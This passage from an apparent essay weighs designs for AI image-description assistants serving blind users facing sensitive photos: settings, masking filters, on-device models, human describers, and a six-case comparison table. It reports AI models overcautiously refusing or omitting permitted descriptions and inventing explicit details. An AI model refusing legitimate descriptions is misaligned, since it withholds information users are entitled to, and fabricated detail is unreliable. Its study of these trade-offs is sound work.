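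Robinson (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, where most of the team works, quotes the researchers calling a complex prompting strategy "a workaround for an existing limitation of the technology". Their 11 participants mostly asked about everyday things like food and clothes, so the study is better evidence about control in general than about nudity or injury.

### Settings for adults and for accessibility apps

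A saved setting would spare users much of this effort. Alharbi, Brewer and Schoenebeck suggest a menu with the options "always allow", "always hide" and "ask every time" for kinds of content that users choose. They designed it to hide content from whoever describes a photograph, but it would also work for controlling what the description includes. A nurse might always allow descriptions of wounds and ask for a notice before descriptions of nudity.

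Letting users choose the categories matters because the people interviewed disagreed about what is sensitive. One woman said that pictures of people kissing are embarrassing in her culture, and a company's fixed list of nudity, violence and death would have no setting for them. A man said that Americans treat medication as very private, while people in the Middle East don't.

An age-verification setting would let the assistant give explicit detail to users who had proved they were adults. It would protect children if the check worked, but it would not protect the person in the picture. Some adults would also dislike giving a company proof of identity to hear what is in their own photographs.

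An accessibility setting could instead rely on the app, whose developer would tell the model that the user is probably blind and needs plain descriptions of anything visible. This should help where the provider's policy permits a description and the model is overcautious, although the model's training may still override the instruction. Where the policy forbids the description, the provider would have to make an exception, as OpenAI already reserves the right to do for particular partners.

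### Requests for models without refusals

Some blind users want models that don't refuse at all. The developer van der Spek (2024) announced PiccyBot, an app that speaks descriptions of pictures, on AppleVis in *New AI app for describing images and video*. In February 2025 a commenter asked about running an openly available model to get less censored descriptions. Van der Spek replied that a properly uncensored model would come eventually, but that it would be expensive to build and newer regular models might well be better by the time it was finished. This is one developer's estimate, but it suggests that users might get franker descriptions from a model that makes more mistakes.

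Explicit descriptions can also be wrong. Another commenter asked a commercial chatbot for a lewd description of a "perfectly boring ordinary photo" and got what the commenter called "truly creative filth". The commenter found it funny, but a blind user who asks for an explicit description of an unfamiliar picture may not be able to tell which parts the model made up.

Some refusals are useful. A model that never refused would presumably describe a sexualised child in detail or try to name the woman in a stolen photograph. Most of the AppleVis commenters who complained about refusals wanted only plain descriptions of adult pictures, which a developer could offer while keeping the other safeguards.

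In PiccyBot, a measure against errors can also cause omissions. To eliminate invented details, van der Spek added an option in April 2025 that combines several models and keeps only the details they all report. This is sensible for most pictures, but with a sensitive one, the most cautious model effectively determines the description, because a wound is dropped if any model leaves it out. For these pictures, it would be better to report the disagreement, for example, "One of three models mentions a cut on his chest."

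### Masking one's own photographs

Blind people often have reasons to hide parts of a photograph from whoever describes it. One woman told Alharbi, Brewer and Schoenebeck that she had called Aira, the service with paid describers, to check one line of a tax form, and the employee began reading out her and her husband's social security numbers. Another woman came home from a medical procedure with a pile of papers and needed a volunteer to find the letter excusing her absence, which the volunteer could do from the headings without reading her diagnosis.

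In both cases, masking would protect the user without withholding anything she wanted to know, if it were precise enough to cover a diagnosis and leave the heading visible. *Beyond Blanket Masking* (2025) examines how finely software should mask photographs taken by blind people.

Most of the people Alharbi, Brewer and Schoenebeck interviewed objected to masking that they couldn't override. One said that the purpose of a description service is to let blind people know what everyone else can see, and called losing that information "a kick in the teeth". The same participant imagined pointing a camera at a pill bottle to read the label and having the app hide it as personal information. None of the participants wanted a company to impose its own list of what users could hide.

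One participant gave the harder example of a blind mother who photographs a naked child because she suspects that someone is hurting the child and wants to know if there are bruises. Most people would consider the picture highly sensitive, but automatic masking would hide what she needs to know about.

In *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?*, Das, Firuj and colleagues (2026) compared masking methods across ten kinds of content, including nudity, medical conditions, children and messy rooms. Their 20 participants, aged 20 to 31, were totally blind or could detect only some light. The researchers read out descriptions of 20 pictures and explained four filters, mostly by comparing them to sounds. For example, they compared blurring to a voice on a bad phone line, and masking with a solid shape to a beep over private information. Participants rated the filters from 1 to 7, and also rated how comfortable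 they would be sharing each picture before and after applying their preferred filter.

No filter was best for everything. Participants significantly preferred blurring to pixelation (replacing part of a picture with large blocks of colour) for five kinds of content, including nudity and medical conditions. Filters made them more comfortable sharing every kind of content with every audience. Median comfort with sharing pictures containing nudity rose from 2.5 to 6.75 for friends, but only from 1 to 3.5 for strangers. One participant felt awkward about sharing such a picture with anyone, even blurred. Das and colleagues write that the gains were largest with strangers, but their medians for nudity show a larger gain with family, from 1.25 to 5.75.

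These results support giving people a choice of filters, but they don't show that the filtered pictures would still be useful, because participants judged imagined filters on pictures that weren't their own, and nobody tested whether a recipient could describe what remained.

The fourth filter replaces the hidden area with invented surroundings. Its median rating was 4 for nudity but only 1 for medical images. It could also mislead people later, because an assistant given a photograph with a wound removed this way will probably describe healthy skin. A black box would at least show that something was missing.

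Users also can't easily check whether a filter has worked. As one woman told Alharbi, Brewer and Schoenebeck, people may believe that something is blurred when it isn't. The software's confidence percentages didn't reassure most participants. *Trying to Piece It Together* (Alharbi, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) later tested other cues in 26 interviews and seven focus groups with blind people. An accessibility site's summary reports that most participants didn't find an object's colour, size or distance useful for detecting masking errors. They preferred the object's name, any text or logo on it, and a description of what was around it. "I have hidden the birth control pills on the water filter" is therefore more useful than "I have hidden a small white object."

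According to the same summary, participants strongly rejected automatic prompts to mask something, which they considered potentially coercive. An assistant can inform the user that "This picture contains nudity" without adding "We recommend hiding this picture," which pushes for a particular decision.

### Keeping the picture on the phone

Processing a photograph on the phone protects everyone in it from having a copy sent to a company. MacRumors reports that iPhones detect nudity in FaceTime video calls this way, so Apple never learns about it. Many blind people would value this, because far fewer disabled users in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey preferred an AI for sensitive reading if a technology company would receive the images.

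However, detecting nudity is much simpler than describing a whole scene. Van der Spek said in February 2025 that openly available models were still too large for most phones. Phones and models have changed since then, but a small model may still miss more than a large one in a data centre.

Running a model on a phone doesn't make its descriptions any franker. It avoids the filters that a company applies on its servers, but the caution learned in training remains. It also prevents the company, or anyone else outside the phone, from detecting misuse, which matters little for a photo of a rash but a great deal for images of child abuse.

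### Calling a person

Human describers can ask why somebody wants to know and adapt their answer. Several participants in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues preferred sighted help for medication because a mistake could be serious. Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026) reports that Aira now offers AI descriptions but plans to keep its few hundred human describers. Some tasks, such as working out how many stairs are left, are still too difficult for its AI. The company has had trouble finding qualified people, and human help costs more than AI.

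One drawback of human describers is that another person sees the picture. After blind customers campaigned for better privacy, Aira added a way to ask its employees to stop recording, but Alharbi, Brewer and Schoenebeck point out that callers cannot check that the recording has stopped. A describer may not want to see a corpse or a stranger's genitals, and some of Be My Eyes' volunteers may be minors.

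An assistant that can't describe a picture should say what kind of picture it appears to be before suggesting that the user call a volunteer. If it says "This appears to be an explicit photograph", the user can decide whether to show it to anyone and can warn the volunteer, who can then decide whether to look.

### The six cases

The table applies these designs to the six test cases from the beginning. It leaves out masking by the user because that mainly helps with the user's own photographs.

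| Case | Disclosed omission | Notice, then detail | Adult or accessibility setting | Processing on the phone | Human describer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own rash, wound or test | Fails if it omits the result | Unnecessary; the user knows the subject | Could prevent needless refusals | Keeps the picture from companies | May be more accurate, but someone else learns about it |
| Unrequested nude | Enough to delete or report it | Lets the recipient choose | May give detail that the person shown never agreed to share | Creates no further copy | Exposes another person to it |
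| News photograph of the dead | Conveys the deaths but not the scene | Works well | Suits regular news readers | Adds little; the picture is public | Works if the describer is willing |
| Stranger in a family photograph | Can leave out the name and describe the face | Unnecessary | Should not unlock names | Keeps the stranger's face from companies | Much like asking a sighted relative |
| Adult image, for pleasure | Withholds what the user wants | Unnecessary; the user knows the subject | Fits best, if the provider allows it | Private, but the model may be weaker | Few people would want the job |
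| Possible sexualised minor | Can identify the problem and stop | Notice only, with no second step | Must not unlock detail | Avoids uploading it, but nobody can detect abuse | Shows the image to another person |

For a news photograph, a notice followed by a full description meets almost every claim. A photograph of the user's own rash or test is also fairly easy to handle, because a plain answer produced on the phone harms nobody else, although the model may still be wrong. Most people in family photographs should be satisfied if the assistant describes their faces without naming them, particularly if no company receives the picture.

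No design is fair to everyone when an explicit photograph shows an adult whose consent the assistant can't establish. A full description wrongs a woman whose former partner shared the picture to humiliate her, but leaving out the body fails a user whose partner sent the picture willingly. Proof of age, a more private phone or a sympathetic describer doesn't help the assistant tell these cases apart. The same problem arises with unrequested nudes and adult images, though a recipient who only wants to know what has arrived just needs a notice that the image is explicit.

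Sexualised images of someone who may be a minor are even harder to handle. A cautious assistant denies a blind user a description of a lawful picture if the person is actually a young-looking adult, but an explicit description would be indefensible if the person is a child. Processing the picture on the phone spares an innocent recipient from uploading illegal material, but it also lets an abuser avoid detection.

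Helping the mother who is looking for bruises should not depend on resolving that conflict. An assistant could tell her the position, size and colour of any marks and say nothing else about the child's body. But if a filter blocks the photograph before it reaches the model, the assistant can't describe the marks at all.
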